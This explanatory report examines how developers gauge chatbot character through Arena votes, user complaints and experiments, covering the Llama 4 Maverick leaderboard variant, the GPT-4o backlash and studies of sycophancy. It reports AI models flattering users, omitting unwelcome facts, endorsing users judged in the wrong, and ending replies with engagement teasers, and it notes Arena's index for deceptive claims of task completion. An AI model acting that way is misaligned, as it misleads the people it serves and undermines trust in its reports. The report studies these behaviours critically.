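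Adjusting for tone doesn't correct for flattery. The instructions told Gemini to judge only the chatbot's manner and to ignore how positive or negative the content was. Both replies to the man with the soup café are warm, so they would probably get the same label. If voters preferred the reply that left out January, the model that wrote it would keep the full benefit of those votes.

### Which traits win votes

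Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis, looks at a much wider range of traits. It describes a toolkit that first appeared in a paper, *Feedback Forensics* (2025). Like VibeCheck, the toolkit has a language model compare pairs of replies. For each of 40 traits, the language model picks the reply that shows more of it, or answers that both or neither do. The toolkit then checks how often these choices match the voters':

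strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the language model picked one reply as having more of the trait. κ is a version of Cohen's kappa, which here equals twice the rate at which the model's pick matches the vote, minus 1. If one reply has clearly more structure in 60% of pairs, and voters choose that reply in 64% of those, then κ is 0.28 and the strength is about 0.17 (0.6 × 0.28). A strength of 1 would mean that one reply had more of the trait in every pair and voters always chose it. A negative strength means that voters tend to choose the reply with less of the trait.

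Findeis applied this to 10,000 English conversations from the Arena, collected between June and August 2024. These were the five most rewarded and five most penalised traits:

| Rewarded | Strength | Penalised | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | More concise | −0.09 |
| More verbose | 0.16 | More avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 | Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
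| More examples | 0.10 | Refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 | Ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 |

Voters reward accuracy, at least as judged by another language model. But they also reward confidence and penalise admissions of uncertainty, so a developer that trained a model to win votes could easily teach it to sound surer than it should. Voters slightly penalise follow-up questions too. Similarly, models that Meta trained to earn hearts asked fewer follow-up questions. The honest café reply does two things that voters penalise, since it raises a doubt and ends by asking about a stall.

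None of these effects is large, and the traits overlap. A longer reply usually has room for more examples, so the table can't show whether length or examples won the vote. A rare trait can also have a low strength score even if it strongly affects votes when it appears. If one reply flattered more than the other in only 5% of pairs, flattery could never score above 0.05, even if voters chose the more flattering reply every time.

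Arena visitors' preferences also depend on the task. They favoured concise replies when they wanted help with a professional email (0.10) but not when they wanted a song (−0.12). Findeis also found a preference for longer replies outside the Arena, in a separate dataset called MultiPref, where its strength was about 0.31 for expert annotators, 0.37 for ordinary annotators and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. A developer that replaced its voters with GPT-4 Turbo would have got a slightly stronger bias towards length.

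### The two Llama 4 Mavericks

Meta released its open model Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. The launch announcement, reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison, said that an "experimental chat version" had a rating of 1417 on the Arena. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, that was better than GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users soon noticed that the rated version was not the one they could download.

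LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. That version's replies were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (The Decoder, 2025). The version Meta released came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

Findeis ran the published prompts through the released version and compared its replies with the Arena version's. The Arena version was more verbose (a strength of 0.97), used more bold and italic type (0.96), was more enthusiastic (0.95) and engaged more actively with the user (0.95). A strength of 0.95 means that the language model judging the replies picked the Arena version as the more enthusiastic in at least 97% of the pairs where it made a choice. The Arena version was also much less concise (−0.75) and slightly worse at keeping to a requested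 format (−0.14).

Verbosity and formatting are also the features Arena voters reward most, and very positive replies do best in the analysis of tone. When Arena adjusted for tone, emoji and formatting, the experimental Maverick was among the models that fell. Style may not explain the whole gap between second place and 32nd, because Meta's extra training may have improved other things too. Nobody has reported whether the Arena version was more or less honest than the released one. People who chose Maverick because of its rating got a chatbot that treated them quite differently from the one voters had liked.

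### Private tests of many variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem went well beyond one model. Its data covered two million votes and 243 models. By the paper's count, Meta had 27 unreleased models on the main Arena under anonymous labels between January and March 2025, and 16 more on the image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main Arena. A developer could see how each of its variants scored and publish only the score of the one it released.

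Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical, because every score depends partly on luck. If a developer entered 27 copies of one model, and each rating had a margin of error of ±21 points, the top-scoring copy's rating would be about 21 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of one of their own models, which got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

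Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. It also objected to a simulation in which private testing greatly raised a model's rating, pointing out that the gain depended on a spread of scores that Singh and colleagues had chosen. They are inconsistent about the size of that gain, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 for 20 in another. Arena estimates that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in.

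Arena is probably right that luck alone can't raise a model's score by much or for long. But testing many variants also selects for traits that voters like, and fresh votes don't remove that effect. If the 27 variants differ in how enthusiastic they are, the developer will tend to pick the one whose enthusiasm voters like best, and next month's voters will probably like it too. Arena argues that any sizeable gain must come from real improvements to the model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. That follows only if the best model is the one that wins the most votes. Picking variants this way is in effect optimising for votes, which can go too far in the same way as training on a reward model.

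Singh and colleagues also complain that the largest companies get the most data. They estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the Arena's test prompts, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. To test how much this data helps, they trained a model on a fixed amount of material and raised the Arena's share of it from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with live voters. The result does suggest that a model can get much better at the kind of question one leaderboard uses without improving much in general.

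The two sides also disagree about fairness. Several of the paper's authors, including its first author, Shivalika Singh, work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard and believed that only favoured companies knew about private testing. Arena answered that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test models under them, and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere in 2025. It also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests the old rules had left this unclear.

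### How developers use the rankings now

LMArena (2025) added that permission to its rules in September 2025. It also began marking a newly released model's score as "preliminary" if the votes came from anonymous testing, until it had enough new votes. Under the current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the developer of a model that gets a public score shortly before release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if it turns out to be different. Developers can still test several variants privately, and Arena still shares the conversations with them to help improve their models.

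An earlier version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, also let the developer choose a system prompt for the model on the leaderboard. The current text doesn't mention this. The same model may behave quite differently in the developer's own product if it has a different prompt there.

Many large developers, including OpenAI, have tested models on the Arena before a wider release, according to Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. None has published a rule for how much a rating counts in a decision to launch, but the pace of releases gives some indication. In November 2024, a Gemini model took first place on the 14th, a new GPT-4o took it on the 20th, and another Gemini model took it back on the 21st. Singh and colleagues think this sequence would be unlikely unless Google had been testing several variants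 at once.

Developers may be tempted to rely on leaderboard ratings because character is hard to measure. In February 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o noticeably chattier and published almost nothing about the change. An Interconnects essay suggested, as one of several guesses, that the company might know only that the new model did better on the Arena or in A/B tests, and be unable to measure which traits had changed.

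Since September 2025, Arena has sold evaluation services to model developers, among other customers, so it has a commercial interest in companies it ranks. That doesn't mean its rankings are biased, and outsiders can check some of its work because it publishes its ranking code and part of its data.

### What a vote establishes

A vote records which of two replies one visitor preferred at the time. Visitors choose to come to the site, and many presumably come to try out models, so a developer can't assume they represent the people who will use its chatbot.

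The average may not even describe the visitors well. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times. The average correlation between a person's ranking and the overall one was 0.04, close to zero, with the Bradley-Terry method and 0.43 with Elo ratings. Much of this disagreement could be noise, because people submitted an average of 59 different prompts each, so each of the 20 models appeared only about six times per person. The large gap between the two methods is another reason not to trust the lower figure. Still, even the higher figure leaves a lot of room for people to want different things from a chatbot.

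Comparing replies side by side has one advantage over rating them one at a time, which is that one reply can reveal what the other omits. If the man with the café saw both replies, he would learn about January from the honest one, and he could check his figures and see that the other had left it out. He might still not vote for the honest reply. If both models flattered him, comparing their replies wouldn't help him notice the omission, and he could only vote for the flattering reply he preferred.

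Voters also can't reward honesty they can't check, and a visitor who asks about a drug interaction usually doesn't know the answer. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had people and language models rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

A rating is also a poor measure of consistency, because it averages over all of a model's conversations. Suppose a model is evenly matched with its opponent, except that it behaves badly in one conversation out of 50 and loses all of those votes. Its win rate falls from 50% to 49%, which lowers its rating by about 7 points. That drop is well within the margin of error after 1,000 votes. If voters liked the bad behaviour and the model won all of those votes instead, its rating would rise by about 7 points.

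Long conversations are slightly better represented than they used to be. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary single-model chats into contests between two models, and in May it began counting the votes, which follow some earlier conversation. Arena found that these voters favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies. It now corrects for both biases. Voters still choose between two possible next replies, though, and can't compare how two models would have treated them over a month.

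Arena has also begun to measure models' conduct without votes. In October 2026 it introduced an Alignment Index to detect unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have finished a task when models work as agents. For BullshitBench, another Arena project, researchers asked more than 80 models questions built on nonsensical premises and counted how often each model clearly objected. The rates ranged from 2% to 91%.

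## Complaints and protests after release

After a model's general release, people who dislike its manner complain on Reddit or X, sometimes in their thousands, and developers read these posts. Such complaints have led OpenAI to bring back one model and change the tone of several others. They expose faults quickly, but they are poor evidence of how common a fault is, and developers can't tell from them whether the character the complainers want would be better.

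### Who posts

The number of posts about a change depends on how many people it affects and how strongly they feel:

posts = users × share affected × chance that an affected user posts

A developer can count its users and the posts complaining about a change, but it doesn't know what share of users the change bothered or what share of those people posted. Suppose 700 million people use a chatbot. One change mildly annoys 20% of them, or 140 million people, and one in 100,000 of those people posts about it, for a total of 1,400 posts. Another change distresses 0.1%, or 700,000 people, and one in 100 of them posts, for a total of 7,000. The second change gets five times as many posts even though it affects far fewer people. The distress may still matter more, but the developer can't tell that from the number of posts.

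People who like a change, or haven't noticed it, rarely post at all.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, complaints filled the r/ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost immediately. Some users had lost a working routine, or suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper models. Others missed GPT-4o. One user wrote, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that the model had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human.

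Many users called the new model cold. In Digital Trends' *‘I lost my only friend’*, one said that ChatGPT used to answer with an optimistic little paragraph and an exclamation mark, but now answered with a single sentence. The article's writer, who used ChatGPT only for work, also found the replies dry and noticed that nearly all of them ended with an offer to do more.

Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4o would return. He said that suddenly removing models people relied on in their work had been a mistake. The model came back only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). In a later announcement, OpenAI (2026) attributed the decision to bring it back to "clear feedback" from an unspecified number of these subscribers, who wanted more time to move creative work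 to another model and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the protest on X using 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read every post. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o and 13% expressed dependence on it for work; both figures include the 6% that expressed both. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". The split between attachment and dependence is rough, because the study's codebook lists one-sided emotional bonds under dependence, while its results count them as attachment. Nearly 59% of the posts fitted none of the study's categories.

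Only 381 accounts wrote these posts, and the ten most active wrote 28% of them. One account posted 79 times in nine days, while more than half of the accounts posted once. A developer that read the hashtag to learn what its users wanted would have read mostly posts by a few dozen people.

Lai also argues that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a protest about rights. The language of rights appeared in 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 15% of the rest. Most of the difference came from 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", about half of which included the language of rights. That is a very small group, and somebody who writes that a change was forced on them is already close to talking about rights, so the link may partly reflect vocabulary. Still, some of the anger was plausibly about how OpenAI made the change. A complaint from a user who would have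 been content with GPT-5 after a month's notice is not evidence that GPT-5 has a worse character.

The complaints about coldness are also hard to interpret because OpenAI had meant to change some of what users missed. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that the company listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. OpenAI had also said GPT-5 was less sycophantic. If the man with the café had posted under #Keep4o that the old model believed in him, he might have been missing its kind words about his menu or its silence about January. Bringing back GPT-4o restored both, though OpenAI could have restored only the kind words.

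Nobody seems to have checked at the time whether the newer models were colder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which appeared seven months after the backlash, found no earlier published study that had tested the users' claims.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its main evidence was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that the vast majority of use had moved to GPT-5.2. It also said the August feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which it said had better personalities and gave users more control over how ChatGPT responds. Business customers could keep using GPT-4o in their own custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026).

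The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people preferred GPT-4o. Only paying subscribers could choose it in ChatGPT. If, hypothetically, one user in 20 pays, then 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had the choice. GPT-4o was also no longer the default, and many people never change a default. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. Some people may have stopped choosing GPT-4o because they no longer got it in the conversations they wanted it for.

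On the other hand, the figure shows that the people who protested were a small minority, and unlike a count of hashtag posts, it includes people who never post. But a small minority can still be a lot of people, since 0.1% of the 700 million weekly users ChatGPT had in August 2025 is 700,000.

Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts on X, written between August 2025 and March 2026. The number of posts peaked around the February retirement, which was higher than the peak in August, even though OpenAI had given two weeks' notice this time and believed that its newer models had fixed the problem. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to analyse gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the change. Each could count towards two reasons:

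| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Manner and quality of the replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent model to move to | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% |

A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts into these categories, so the percentages are approximate. The accounts wrote an average of ten posts each, and a few prolific accounts could easily have shifted the percentages.

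Wu concludes that a technically newer model isn't necessarily a replacement for users. The posts support that for the people who wrote them, but they don't contradict OpenAI's figure, because nearly everybody could have moved on happily while several thousand people found nothing as good. The two kinds of evidence still suggest different decisions. Neither measures what the model did for the people who used it, since OpenAI's figure counts use and the posts record what people said they valued. The protesters' description of the model as caring was also in dispute, as a member of OpenAI's technical staff had called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" in a post they later deleted.

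Outsiders may never be able to settle that dispute. When Wu's study appeared in August 2026, the latest fixed version of GPT-4o that OpenAI offered to programmers dated from November 2024. The later version that people had been talking to was no longer available, so nobody outside the company could test whether it was warmer or more flattering than its successors.

### A series of tone changes

OpenAI kept adjusting ChatGPT's manner throughout the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe these changes:

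| Date | Model | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | A more conversational default personality, better at adapting its tone |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | A more measured and grounded tone |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats, dead ends and overly declarative phrases |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teaser-style phrases |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural conversation, with fewer overlong or bullet-heavy replies |

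In its notes on GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI wrote that the model "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and the flow of conversation, and that problems in these areas don't always show up in benchmarks. OpenAI therefore needs complaints to find the problems that benchmarks miss. But it didn't say in the notes how much feedback there was, whether it came from ratings or from posts, or whether users liked the result.

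The clearest complaint was that GPT-5.3 Instant ended replies by hinting at something it hadn't yet told the user, with phrases such as "You'll never believe…", as if to keep the conversation going. TechRadar's French article *ChatGPT jugé “trop robotique”* (2026) reports that users had already found custom instructions to stop this. OpenAI announced its fix 13 days after the model's release, and the article's writer noticed the difference at once. On the day of the announcement, Altman wrote that he broadly agreed with a user who had called "humanity" ChatGPT's most distinctive trait.

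A complaint about teasers is much easier to act on than one about coldness, because the developer can search a sample of replies for the phrases, count them, change the model and count again. But a crude penalty on closing questions would also discourage useful ones. The honest café reply ends with a question that helps the man decide, whereas a teaser withholds something he could have had already.

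Responding to one set of complaints can also cause another. In August 2025 users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and in November there were complaints that its successor, GPT-5.1, was overfamiliar. OpenAI may have overcorrected, or different people may have been complaining. Posts alone can't show which, because the people who wanted more warmth in August had no reason to post again if they got it.

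### The trial merger of Chat and Work

By late 2026, ChatGPT had separate modes for conversation and tasks. In early November, Mangalam (2026), in *OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one ChatGPT experience*, reported the plan to combine them, and a trial with a small group of Pro subscribers began later that month. One subscriber in the trial complained on Reddit that every bit of personality they had worked to create was gone, and that casual chat now brought constant offers beginning "would you like me to…". The same habit had annoyed Digital Trends' writer in 2025.

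TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* illustrates the difference with the two old modes' replies when asked how they were. Work mode's reply was polite and brief. Chat mode added an emoji, commented on the week's AI news and asked the writer how he was, which shows a different tone but not necessarily a different character.

The complaints also had several possible causes. One critic blamed the new model, GPT-6.2 Sol, and another wanted OpenAI to keep the older GPT-5.6. Others objected that Chat and Work would now share a usage limit, as described in Mint's *ChatGPT users may hit limits faster as OpenAI combines Chat and Work* (2026). Users angry about paying the same for less may well find the chatbot's manner worse too.

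TechRadar's writer struggled to find anybody who had the new version and liked it. This is weak evidence that nobody liked it, because satisfied users in a small trial have little reason to post. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by then, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), and the press reports quote only a handful of them.

OpenAI invited feedback on the trial and planned to extend the merged limits to more users in December. The OpenAI statements that Mint reports are about usage, including a promise that chats with the fast Instant model would not count towards the limit. If OpenAI chose the trial group at random, the trial could also serve as an A/B test of personality that includes subscribers who never post.

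### What Reddit users wrote about flattery

People also complain about flattery when they notice it. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from r/ChatGPT, written by 54,014 users between July and December 2025. They searched for 73 words related to sycophancy, because many people describe it without using that word.

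Some users had tested ChatGPT quite carefully. One, who had relied on it while building a start-up, began proposing deliberately weak ideas, and it supported all of them. Others reworded the same question to suggest different opinions and checked whether the answer changed, or gave the same work to rival chatbots. One noticed that ChatGPT told them they were right whenever they pushed back, even when they were wrong. These reports are more informative than a thumbs-down because they describe a procedure the developer can repeat.

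Users' memories are less reliable. One user recalled that GPT-4o's April release was objective and that the model became too agreeable after May. But in April 2025, OpenAI released the update that it later withdrew for making the model too agreeable.

Opinion in the forum was divided. Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.5% of the discussions expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and 10% positive ones. They based these estimates on word counts, which they warn aren't true rates. A sarcastic remark about a "beautiful" answer could count as praise. The researchers' own reading confirms that both views exist, but the near-tie doesn't show that opinion was evenly split in the forum, let alone among ChatGPT's users. Users who liked the affirmation were often dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis, and a few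 credited it with saving their lives.

Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing sycophancy entirely may be misguided, and that chatbots should adapt to the context. Their evidence supports being kind to people in distress more strongly than it supports telling them what they want to hear, because users who felt better may have been helped by patience and warmth, which an honest chatbot can also offer. But one user on the same forum had been certain that a project would succeed because ChatGPT praised it, and lost all motivation on realising that the praise meant little. Before then, this user would presumably have reported that the chatbot was helping.

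In the same months, users complained that GPT-5 was cold and that it agreed with everything. Both complaints could be accurate, because a model can be terse and still give way whenever the user objects. Making GPT-5 friendlier would have dealt with the coldness without changing how readily it agreed.

### From a complaint to a finding

The main advantage of complaints is speed. Users objected to GPT-5 within hours, while a study of its effects on them would have taken months. Complaints also helped end the April 2025 update within days. A developer may not need complaints to find faults that software can already count. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini in less than a week because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. Complaints are most useful for faults that nobody thought to count, such as Claude's lapses in 2025 or an overfamiliar manner.

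Some complaints guide a developer better than others, depending on what they are about. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work in July 2026, users objected that their limits ran out quickly and that they couldn't find their chats. OpenAI didn't have to work out whether users should be able to find their chats. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* quotes the company's product lead as saying that his team spent 24 hours reading feedback, analysing usage and talking to users. The team then reset the limits and promised to put chats back in the sidebar.

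That question does arise when users want a model that is warmer or less inclined to argue. The developer can first test the complaint with a blind comparison of the old and new models, in which people judge warmth and honesty separately. It can then ask a random sample of users, most of whom will never have posted, how often they have noticed the problem. These checks would show whether the complaint is accurate and how many users share it, but not whether those users would be better off with the character they prefer.

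### Personality settings

OpenAI's most general response has been to let users choose. Its January 2026 announcement describes base styles such as Friendly and controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and users can also adjust the amount of emoji. This is a sensible answer for tone, because people who want one dry sentence and people who want a cheerful paragraph can both have what they like, and OpenAI no longer has to guess which the majority prefers.

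The company still has to choose the default, which matters most because many users will never open the menu. The January change to GPT-5.2 altered the default personality. The company can't decide what the default should be from figures on how many people select each style alone, because people who keep the default may like it or may not know they have a choice.

Training a model for one optional personality can also change how it behaves in other settings. OpenAI's reward for the Nerdy personality made the model bring up goblins more often, even with users who had never selected it. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. If a reward for an optional friendly style also favoured agreement, a habit of agreeing with users could spread in the same way.

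The settings also leave open how honest each personality should be. A Friendly chatbot could mention January gently or leave it out, and users can't tell which to expect from a slider marked "warmth". By a rough word count, about 8% of the Reddit discussions in Noshin and colleagues' study concerned custom instructions for reducing sycophancy. The start-up founder who had tested ChatGPT with weak ideas told it to challenge faulty reasoning, and reported that it then did. But the founder already knew about ChatGPT's sycophancy, which the man with the café doesn't know about.

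## Experiments on whether people prefer what serves them

Ratings, return visits and votes all reflect users' choices, so a developer that relies on them assumes that people mostly choose what is good for them. Economists call this assumption revealed preference. Experiments with chatbots only partly support it. People often reject bad answers and tire of gushing ones, but they give higher ratings to replies that falsely assure them they did nothing wrong.

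### A user in two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how a website can make its users worse off even when its operators sincerely want to please them. In the paper's example, a party guest eats most of a bowl of potato chips, and the host, seeing how much the guest likes them, refills the bowl. The guest may have been hoping that somebody would take it away. The paper focuses on feeds of posts and videos, but its model also fits some uses of a chatbot.

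In the model, every user has an impulsive self and a considered self. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The considered self decides whether staying is worth the time, and the model treats the considered self's preferences as the person's real ones. Let v be the average value of an item to the considered self, and W the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each item, the considered self still wants more with probability q, and the impulsive self insists on another with probability p, which the paper calls "moreishness".

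The considered self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once it has had enough, impulse keeps the person there for a further p/(1 − p) items, which are worth nothing and cost W each. So, on average,

use = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected welfare is negative, the considered self stays away and use drops to zero.

Suppose q is 0.8, v is 2 and W is 1. The considered self then wants five items and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens if the developer makes the items more moreish and changes nothing else.

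| Moreishness (p) | Items used | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Use peaks at ten items when p is about 0.83, where the user gains nothing. A developer that tracked only use would see steady progress until the user suddenly left.

The developer could also have raised use from five items to eight by making the items interesting for longer. If q rises to 0.875 and p stays at 0, the user wants and uses eight items and has a welfare of 8 instead of 2. The average session is equally long in both cases, so its length doesn't indicate which change the developer made.

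Making items more moreish can sometimes benefit users. Suppose that wit makes each item more valuable as well as harder to leave, so that v is 2 + 0.8p. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, welfare rises from 5 to 6. It then falls to 4.2 when p reaches 0.8, while use rises throughout. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if no item is very moreish and all are worth about the same, maximising use gives users nearly the best possible result. When maximising use conflicts with maximising welfare, the version with the most use is either more moreish than the best version for the user, or holds their interest for longer with items of lower value. A chatbot that ends its replies with teasers does the first, and one that spreads a short answer over five messages does the second.

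In this model, a person's considered self knows roughly what the visits are worth, which is why the person eventually leaves. The model can therefore explain why someone regrets an evening of idle chat, but it can't explain the trouble of the man with the café, because his considered self is as misinformed as his impulsive one.

### Advice about a quarrel

The most direct experiments on flattery are in Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The team first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed something the user had done or was considering. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The models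 also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more. Cheng and colleagues give an overall figure of 49% more. They don't make clear whether these increases are in percentage points. The models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the advice requests if they are, and about 58% if the increases are relative.

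The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Forum users had judged the original posters to be in the wrong, but participants didn't know this. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either took their side or didn't. In all three, the team randomly assigned each person to one kind of reply. The table shows how much the flattering replies changed people's answers, in points on a 1-to-7 scale.

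| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to ask it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

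The effects were all in the same direction but were smallest for real quarrels, about which people presumably had firmer opinions. Of the people who had received flattering replies, 50% apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person, compared with 75% of those who had not. This may be because the flattering replies seldom mentioned the other person's point of view.

In the first experiment, half of the replies had a warm, human-like tone and half a neutral, machine-like one. The tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but whether the reply endorsed their behaviour did. A developer that responded to complaints about flattery by only making the tone more neutral would therefore leave the harmful part in place. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. Those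 participants trusted it more and rated it higher than people who thought it came from an AI, but it didn't sway them any more.

People did prefer the flattering model, but only moderately. Based on the margins of error for the real quarrels, if you picked one person from each group at random, the one who had talked to the flattering model would give the higher quality rating roughly 59% of the time. Over thousands of ratings, that would look like a clear win for the flattering model.

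Each participant had only one conversation, and people who say they would ask a chatbot again may not do so. The experiments also had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement, so the results can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. In the experiment on real quarrels, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm in this respect, although the only judgment of who was wrong came from a Reddit forum.

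Participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair". They thought they were getting an honest opinion, which is presumably what they wanted, so it is less likely that they rated the models highly because they knowingly enjoyed being flattered.

### Agreement and truth in training data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the same preference in training data. They took 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for one of the company's datasets. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive, and estimated how much each feature affected the person's choice. No feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects,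 but truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

The two preferences are a problem for a developer only when they conflict, so the researchers tested cases where they do. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote three kinds of reply to a user who believed one. The first only corrected the user, the second corrected the user and explained why, and the third agreed as convincingly as possible. To make the third kind convincing, they generated 4,096 attempts and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

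The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the convincing agreement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreement higher in 45% of cases. Human raters also usually chose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. An honest reply is therefore much more likely to be preferred if it gives its reasons. The café reply that cites ninety customers a day in January should do better than one that just calls the plan a bad idea.

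The human raters didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so they had no reason to want them confirmed. The researchers also didn't let them look anything up, so their errors probably came from being unable to tell which reply was true. A user who holds the misconception has the same difficulty and also wants to hear that it is true.

Training on these preferences had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the team generated up to 32 replies to each prompt and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model rated highest, the replies became less likely to repeat a user's mistake or to change a factual answer to suit the user. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat a user's mistake and to give an argument more praise when the user liked it. Some sycophancy existed before reinforcement learning, so human ratings can't be its only source.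 A reward model rewards many qualities at once, and the net effect on sycophancy depends on the training method and the model's earlier behaviour.

### Warmth and accuracy

The analysis of tone in Arena votes suggested that people like warm replies. This preference would be harmless if developers could make a model warmer without changing anything else. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether they can in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer while trying to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, and asked each model questions with known answers before and after the training.

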